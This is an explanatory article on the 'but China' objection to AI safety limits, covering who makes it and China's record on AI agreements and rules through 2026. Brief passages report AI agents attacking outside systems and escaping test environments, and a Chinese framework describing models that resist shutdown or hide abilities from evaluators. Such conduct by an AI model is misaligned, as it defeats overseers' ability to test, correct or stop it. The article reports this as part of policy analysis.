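# The "but China" argument: would Beijing never accept limits on AI?

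## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

The "but China" argument holds that limits on American AI developers are futile because China would never accept similar ones. It is a common reply to proposals for AI safety rules in the United States. President Donald Trump gave a version of it on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but added that losing the American edge over China would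 threaten national security.

Trump was answering a three-step plan that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every company building frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

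An American law that imposed the first two steps would be a unilateral rule, binding developers in the United States whatever other countries did. The last step calls for a mutual limit, which each country accepts on condition that the other does too. A mutual limit goes well beyond a declaration, which is a joint political statement with no legal force and no penalty for breach. It also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement, and Amodei presents the embedded evaluators as the key to this. Trump's reply, if it works, works only against the unilateral part of the plan, because under the last step China would be slowing down too.

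### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It matters greatly which country leads in AI.
2. Limits on AI development slow whoever adopts them.
3. China will not adopt such limits.
4. Therefore American limits only hand China the lead.

Many people who worry about AI safety accept the first premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thought every month of lead would also matter for safety, because two closely matched rivals would abandon caution. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

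The second premise holds for only some rules. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, argued that strong regulation of large training runs would slow American developers, that incident reporting or clearer liability for harms need not, and that curbs on publishing research would slow foreign developers more than American ones. This forum post was also an early use of the label, and was first titled "'But China': Some cruxes for some domestic AI regulation". Stein-Perlman removed the phrase after a reader objected that China belonged in the discussion from the start, not only as an objection, but still thought it described a real consideration, a rule's effect on the American lead, which is distinct from the rule's effects if the lead survives.

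The short form of the argument leaves out numbers it needs to get from its premises to its conclusion. It doesn't specify how much a given rule would slow American companies, how far behind China is, or how well export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers, keep it there. A rule that delayed American companies by two weeks would not erase a six-month lead. Stein-Perlman listed these questions, along with whether a company could escape a rule by moving abroad and whether Washington would repeal the rule once the lead began to shrink. In 2023, Stein-Perlman leaned towards the argument, guessing that the government should avoid slowing the leading laboratories much unless foreign ones proved further behind than they seemed or American ones proved less safe by comparison.

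The word "only" in the conclusion also needs defending, because a safety rule may prevent an accident in an American laboratory regardless of what Beijing does.

### Three claims that run together

By August 2026, "but China" had become the name for a habitual reply in American arguments over AI policy. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had just spent two weeks in China, estimated in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that about half of these arguments stop at a "but China" endpoint. Someone proposes a duty, a standard or a pause, and someone else answers that China does not care about safety, that it will never slow down, and that any American restraint would only help Beijing. Speakers tend to make these claims together, but they are separate, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

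The first claim, that China would never agree to a mutual limit, is a prediction about diplomacy. We can test it against what Beijing has agreed to and what it has refused, from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks to Xi Jinping's meetings with Trump.

A sceptic may say instead that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. The sceptic is then no longer predicting that China would refuse limits, and the dispute is over whether Beijing means what it says and whether anyone could catch a breach. The risk of cheating is a reason to insist on verification, which would be irrelevant if China refused to sign at all.

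The claim that American rules are pointless or harmful unless China matches them is about unilateral rules, and it could be false even if China never signs anything. The United States could act alone and stay ahead if the rule slowed it little enough or its lead were long enough. Scott Alexander argues along these lines in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and so does Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The claim could also be true even if China were willing to talk, if an American rule passed before any deal used up the lead for nothing. It doesn't address what many of its targets propose, because most people who discuss a pause in AI development want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

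### How the argument spread

American technology companies cited Chinese competition as an argument against regulation well before anyone proposed safety rules for frontier models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats his testimony as an early example of the argument. A press photographer also photographed his notes for a congressional hearing that year. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the notes on splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

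The institute traces the same argument through later policy disputes. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper opposing a set of antitrust bills on national security grounds. Twelve former senior security officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China as a reason to oppose a federal privacy bill. Yet in those years Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and expanding its data protection law. The lobbyists' portrayal of China as a place without rules was therefore wrong at the time, though that is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept on frontier AI.

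Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the argument to AI safety in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China sees AI as an instrument of population control and means to export it, so the West should pursue the technology with maximum force and speed. Later that month, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) also argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

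After the essay, technology companies and investors paid to promote the argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. The firm later joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme.

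The Trump administration took up the argument in January 2025. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full page in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a letter and a five-point plan. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the revocation by saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks's objection was that the order was unilateral, which is the third claim in its plainest form. The administration's AI Action Plan later that year promised to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state rules in pursuit of "global dominance". OpenAI's submission to the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for, among other things, looser copyright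 limits on training data to help beat China.

By September 2026, the case against limits on AI rested on two arguments. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists competition with China alongside the view of Trump and his allies that the safety warnings are overblown or self-serving. Trump had told reporters in Ireland that critics were raising "things that won't happen", and held that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president", according to *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026). The second argument does not depend on China, because someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary would have no use for safety rules even if Beijing adopted the same ones.

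Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, added that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan endangers both ways of winning, because it calls for someone always to be in charge of a model and able to withdraw it, which nobody can do once the parameters are public. By Leavy's account, China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. The feared loss in open-weight models is of customers and influence abroad, and a limit on the largest training runs might barely affect it.

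Many of these speakers stood to gain. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and two of Trump's leading AI appointees came from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". These interests are good reason to check the speakers' facts, but they do not make the argument false, and Transformer accepts that some who make it are sincere. The critics have ties too. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, and Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast. The companies' policy positions are more revealing than these ties, because companies cite the same race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export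 controls so that America stays ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

### The argument from a defender of safety rules

Amodei made the most forceful statement of the third premise in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, eight months before he called for a slowdown. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and emerges almost by itself from enough data and computing power, so whatever one company declines to build, another will build nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He didn't "see how we could possibly convince them to stop", because the economic and military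 value of AI is enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise to forgo it.

This version would apply to any government that valued the prize and could not be sure its rival was abstaining. It is harder to answer than Andreessen's because it does not assume that China is unusually malicious. It also covers two of the three claims, because without enforcement a government has little reason to sign an agreement or to comply with one it has signed. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called the objection that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed the United States down "absolutely correct".

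Yet Amodei never drew the usual conclusion. The January essay proposes denying China chips and chipmaking equipment to give the democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully under common rules. By September he had added coordination with authoritarian governments to his list of steps, while warning that compliance would be hard to verify. He had changed his mind about the need to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. Neither development is evidence about China, but together they raised his estimate of the danger and made him willing to give up more to reduce it.

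### What the race does to lawmaking

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines what happens when legislators accept the argument. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Abiri argues that lawmakers who hold this belief come to hear "regulation" as "strategic disadvantage" and lower their ambitions at home, while international coordination is reduced to declarations of principle. The starkest American case is the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it, but the measure never became law.

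Abiri finds the same rhetoric in China, which is why the paper's title includes the word "mutually". An incident reported in Transformer illustrates how the rhetoric might spread between countries. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's new Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, Americans who predict that China will refuse limits are helping to cause that refusal.

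Abiri argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows development considerably, and racing without safeguards leaves a country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three, though the evidence that regulation can help innovation comes largely from environmental law, which is a doubtful guide to frontier models. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, which Abiri takes to mean that countries are giving up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. A defender of the "but China" argument could take the same figure to mean that a country with so small a lead must not slow down at all. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how much a particular rule would slow development, and whether the American lead lies in the models, which rivals can match within months,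 or in the chips that train and run them.

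## What has Beijing agreed to, and what has it refused?

Since November 2023, China has joined several international statements on the risks of AI, some alongside dozens of governments and some with the United States alone. None legally binds Beijing, and none caps the size or ability of any AI model. China has also turned down more detailed texts, and the United States has refused one that China signed. This record refutes the broadest form of the "but China" argument, that Beijing will agree to nothing. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept a mutual limit, because none of these texts contains an American offer of one.

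### Bletchley, November 2023

China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in a common declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had invited China even though critics told him not to. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that others had warned him that "we could never get an agreement with them", and said that both groups were wrong.

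The governments described the danger in stronger terms than many American politicians do today. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them. They resolved to identify these risks together, build "respective risk-based policies" at home and support a network of safety research.

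The governments that signed the declaration did not agree to slow AI development. It contains no cap on training, no condition for releasing a model and no penalty. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances", and they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. China and the United States could both honour all of this while building frontier models as fast as their chips allowed.

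A smaller group at Bletchley agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants ten countries, the European Union, and ten American and European AI companies and cloud providers, but not China. Sunak described the partners as "like-minded governments", which suggests that the organisers never meant to include Beijing. China's absence is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse joint testing.

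### Geneva and Seoul, 2024

Two weeks after Bletchley, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI risk. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss American export controls, which China's Foreign Ministry afterwards called "restrictions and suppression", but Washington had already ruled out bargaining over them. The delegation also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

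The Geneva talks stalled over what to discuss. Chinese officials had reason to raise export controls first, because the controls already limit Chinese AI without China's consent. American officials regard the controls as protecting the American lead and did not want to trade them for promises about safety, so they had reason to keep the two subjects separate. Neither side got as far as proposing a limit on both countries' models.

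A week later South Korea and Britain held the follow-up to Bletchley in Seoul. China took part in the ministers' session but did not join 27 countries and the European Union in the ministerial statement. Those governments promised to work on thresholds, levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. A real limit would need thresholds, so this refusal supports the sceptics, although the statement was a declaration like the one at Bletchley and set no threshold itself. At the same summit the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies in a voluntary pledge to set such thresholds for themselves, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Nothing enforces the pledge, but on paper it is stricter than anything the Chinese government has accepted.

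China also did not join the approximately 60 countries, including the United States, that endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", a declaration on military AI, in Seoul that September. China had endorsed a vaguer call to action on the same subject at The Hague the year before. One of the Blueprint's points was that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

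Two months after declining the Blueprint, Xi accepted much the same point from Biden. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and the other side's may differ. In this case, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words, except that it has "stressed" where the American text has "affirmed".

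Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that American and Chinese leaders had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter reminded him that China had refused the Seoul text and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", he answered. "We had this agreement today." The one-sentence statement therefore took up to a year to obtain, and according to Sullivan, nobody was about to take the step it concerned.

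Sullivan saw no imminent risk that either government would hand its nuclear weapons to an AI system. He worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought they should begin with a simple principle and build on it. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between lines Xi Biden's last meeting* identified the sentence as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

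A fair objection is that two matching readouts are not an agreement. Sullivan had said the White House would present the sentence as one, but there is no joint document or signature, and either government can drop the sentence from its next summary without breaking a formal commitment. Sullivan conceded that he had no assurance the incoming Trump administration would act on it. The public record also depends on what each side chooses to publish. China's readout left out two points in the American one, on the need to address AI risks and on prudence in developing military AI, though both appear in a longer account that the ministry's spokesperson gave the same day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

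The sentence is also narrow. It rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but leaves both countries free to use AI to spot incoming missiles, choose targets or advise the person who decides. It does not limit the training of frontier models. It also gives neither side a way to verify that the other is complying. Verification would probably require access to each state's most secret computer systems.

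Still, Lima makes it harder to treat China's refusal of the Blueprint as proof of what Beijing will never accept. China rejected the principle in a document that dozens of countries had drafted, then accepted it in a private negotiation with Washington. The setting may have mattered more than the content. Or Beijing may have wanted to avoid the Blueprint's other provisions and accepted this one because it had to give up nothing.

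The two governments had also cooperated easily at the United Nations that year, each co-sponsoring the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI.

### Paris, February 2025

At the next summit in the Bletchley series, held in Paris in February 2025, China was one of about 60 signatories of the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

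China gave up little by signing the Paris statement, which dealt more with access to AI and its sustainability than with catastrophic risk. Many safety researchers thought it a step back from Bletchley. Signing it does not show that Beijing had become more cautious than Washington. But China had accepted the text, and the Trump administration refused to sign because it objected to the regulation itself, not because China was cheating or holding out.

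### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi issued no joint statement, according to AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a planned dialogue on AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed it the following week, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman added only that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance.

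This was a promise to talk, made two years after the Geneva talks had lapsed, as the two governments were easing their 2025 trade confrontation. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that Washington had relaxed some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and that Beijing had suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. The same contributor counted the start of new institutions for managing shared vulnerabilities among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching" achievements.

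On September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of the summit, the White House had announced an agreement. China agreed to the channel without any concession on chips written into it, although the dispute over chips had contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks in 2024.

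The two governments described the outcome differently. The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents, a standing "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a further high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xi expressed willingness to cooperate, telling Trump that the two sides "can" continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

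The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in Chinese accounts of the next summit, Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence. The word itself matters little, but the difference is a small reason not to assume that one government's account of an agreement matches the other's.

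At most, the channel obliges each side to warn the other after something has gone wrong. It does not limit any AI system, and even the duty to warn is vague. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, shortly before the November summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, a government could always justify keeping quiet about an accident by claiming it was not serious enough to report. The channel could still be useful, since a warning about a runaway system might prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

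At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, while Xi urged safeguards, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) both reported. The second also reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would lead the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods would go beyond the Geneva agenda and might one day help each country check the other's claims, but it would not stop either from releasing a model that failed the tests.

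Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their positions differed more sharply. Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Russian-language report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump's remarks are compatible if he will accept informal understandings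 with Beijing but not international rules.

On the public record of that day, the American president was the one resisting limits, which makes "China would never agree" an odd reason for Washington not to ask. This doesn't show that Xi would have agreed. He named no cap, threshold or inspection, and he risked little by calling for human control when the other side had already ruled out global rules, because nobody would ask him to act on it.

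Another outcome from Shenzhen better supports the sceptics. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks. Reuters noted that Trump has wanted a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals since his first term, and that China has consistently refused, saying its own arsenal is much smaller. If Beijing reasons about AI in the same way, it will keep endorsing principles but reject any cap that would hold it in second place. The comparison is imperfect because a cap on future AI models, unlike a freeze on warheads, could let China catch up to the same ceiling as the United States. Washington would find that kind of cap harder to offer.

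### Did they agree on military decisions?

The next day, Bessent made the most substantial claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the two countries had extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all military decisions.

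China has not clearly confirmed this agreement. Xi's sentence about human control, as Xinhua reported it, is about AI as a whole and does not mention the armed forces. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting. The public evidence for the agreement is an American official's description of it, whereas in Lima both governments published the same commitment within a day.

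Bessent's own wording also shifted, from "any military decisions" to the launch of a "major military operation". Taken literally, the first phrase would rule out weapons that choose their own targets, a serious restriction on both armies. The second would rule out almost nothing, because no government is likely to start a war without a person deciding to. Until the two sides publish a text, there is no way to tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either.

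Bessent also insisted that competition would continue. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes mentions a dialogue session in its report on the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

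The table below sets out the main texts and agreements, including those that one side refused.

| Date | Text or agreement | Who accepted it | Binding? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China and US | No | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | US; China stayed out | No | Nothing yet; promises work on risk thresholds |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI | US; China stayed out | No | Calls for human control over nuclear weapons use |
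| Nov 2024 | Lima readouts | China and US | No | Reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | China; US refused | No | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Plan for an AI dialogue | China and US | No | Nothing |
| Sept 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | China and US | No | Nothing; provides for warnings after an incident |
| Nov 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Both, according to Bessent | No | Unclear without a published text |

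## Does Beijing mean it, and would it keep a deal?

A government can promise to keep AI under human control without giving anything up. Steps that require some sacrifice, such as delaying a product, weakening a model or letting inspectors into a data centre, are better evidence of what Beijing wants, but they are much rarer.

### What officials have said

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He compared it to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate without working brakes. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore until it does harm. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity, according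 to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He called for wider agreement on how to balance AI's development against its security, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The conference also issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals. But Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely, judged in its *Special Edition* that the plan's implementation remained unclear.

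Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and later for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Right after the first appeal, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not name the United States, but Washington cites national security to justify its chip export controls, a sticking point at the Geneva talks.

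All three men warned about AI and complained that richer or stronger countries were shutting others out, but none proposed a specific limit. Still, the speeches matter inside China, where officials and state-funded researchers take their cue from the leadership. Once Xi has spoken of loss of control, a Chinese scientist can work on that risk without seeming to repeat an American scare.

### What the rules cover

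China's main binding rule on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, dates from August 2023. Companies whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the test. The company must draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The standard covers five kinds of risk (political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses) but not bioweapons or loss of control.

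The Measures do not apply to a model that its developer keeps away from the Chinese public, so a company could train a dangerous model in its own laboratory without being subject to them. Yet they show that Beijing will hold back its own companies when it cares enough, even though the delays they caused served political control more than safety. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, while ChatGPT was spreading around the world.

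The binding rules of 2026 also deal mostly with everyday harms. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but it creates no new legal duties, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

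Chinese official guidance addresses catastrophic risk from AI. In September 2024, a safety framework drawn up under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, listed the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

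China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, goes further in the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction may escape human control. It wants research into common norms for catastrophic risks. Much the same dangers led Amodei to call for a slowdown. But the committee also names innovation as the first priority, and the framework does not bind developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous edition as "not a binding regulatory document", but said it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

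Priorities may also differ at lower levels of the state. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle. If that law required developers to test for loss of control before release and to hold back any model that failed, it would be the first time Beijing had shown, by accepting a real sacrifice, that it takes the danger as seriously as political content.

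### Research and company practice

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) came out that May. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) put the monthly figure at about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026. These counts don't measure quality, and AI research of every kind was growing. Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has published how much money reaches independent researchers.

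In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested 18 American and Chinese models for seven risks: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for danger it considered intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's report, found no model past a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models had crossed it for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. A treaty would need thresholds like these, and state-funded Chinese scientists have shown that they can write and test them.

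The record of Chinese companies is worse. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31. Only nine of the models had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but private tests cannot reassure a rival government.

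Several Chinese AI companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Tencent (2026) promised to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its new model Hy4. The 81-page document included outside evaluations of frontier risks. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, this was a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu carried out security reviews and released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Thorbecke thinks the growing Chinese work on such risks is "punching holes" in the "but China" argument.

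The most telling of these steps are the two that made a product worse. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data on which it trained Hy4. Customers value cybersecurity skill, so both companies gave up something they could have sold. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence, because a closed model also earns more than one anyone can download.

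These are voluntary measures from a handful of companies over a few weeks, and they concern misuse more than loss of control. Concordia AI, which tests frontier models independently, reported in *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. American models had also escaped from tests that summer, so the incident doesn't show that Chinese developers are uniquely careless.

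### Three reasons for doubt

One objection is that Chinese officials mean something else by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the regime. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk that began with hostile forces using fake audio and video to stir up unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, not slower development. SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, uses the essay in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) to argue that China's debate is about control and speed, while the American one is about safety and speed. It also questions whose control Xi means by "human control".

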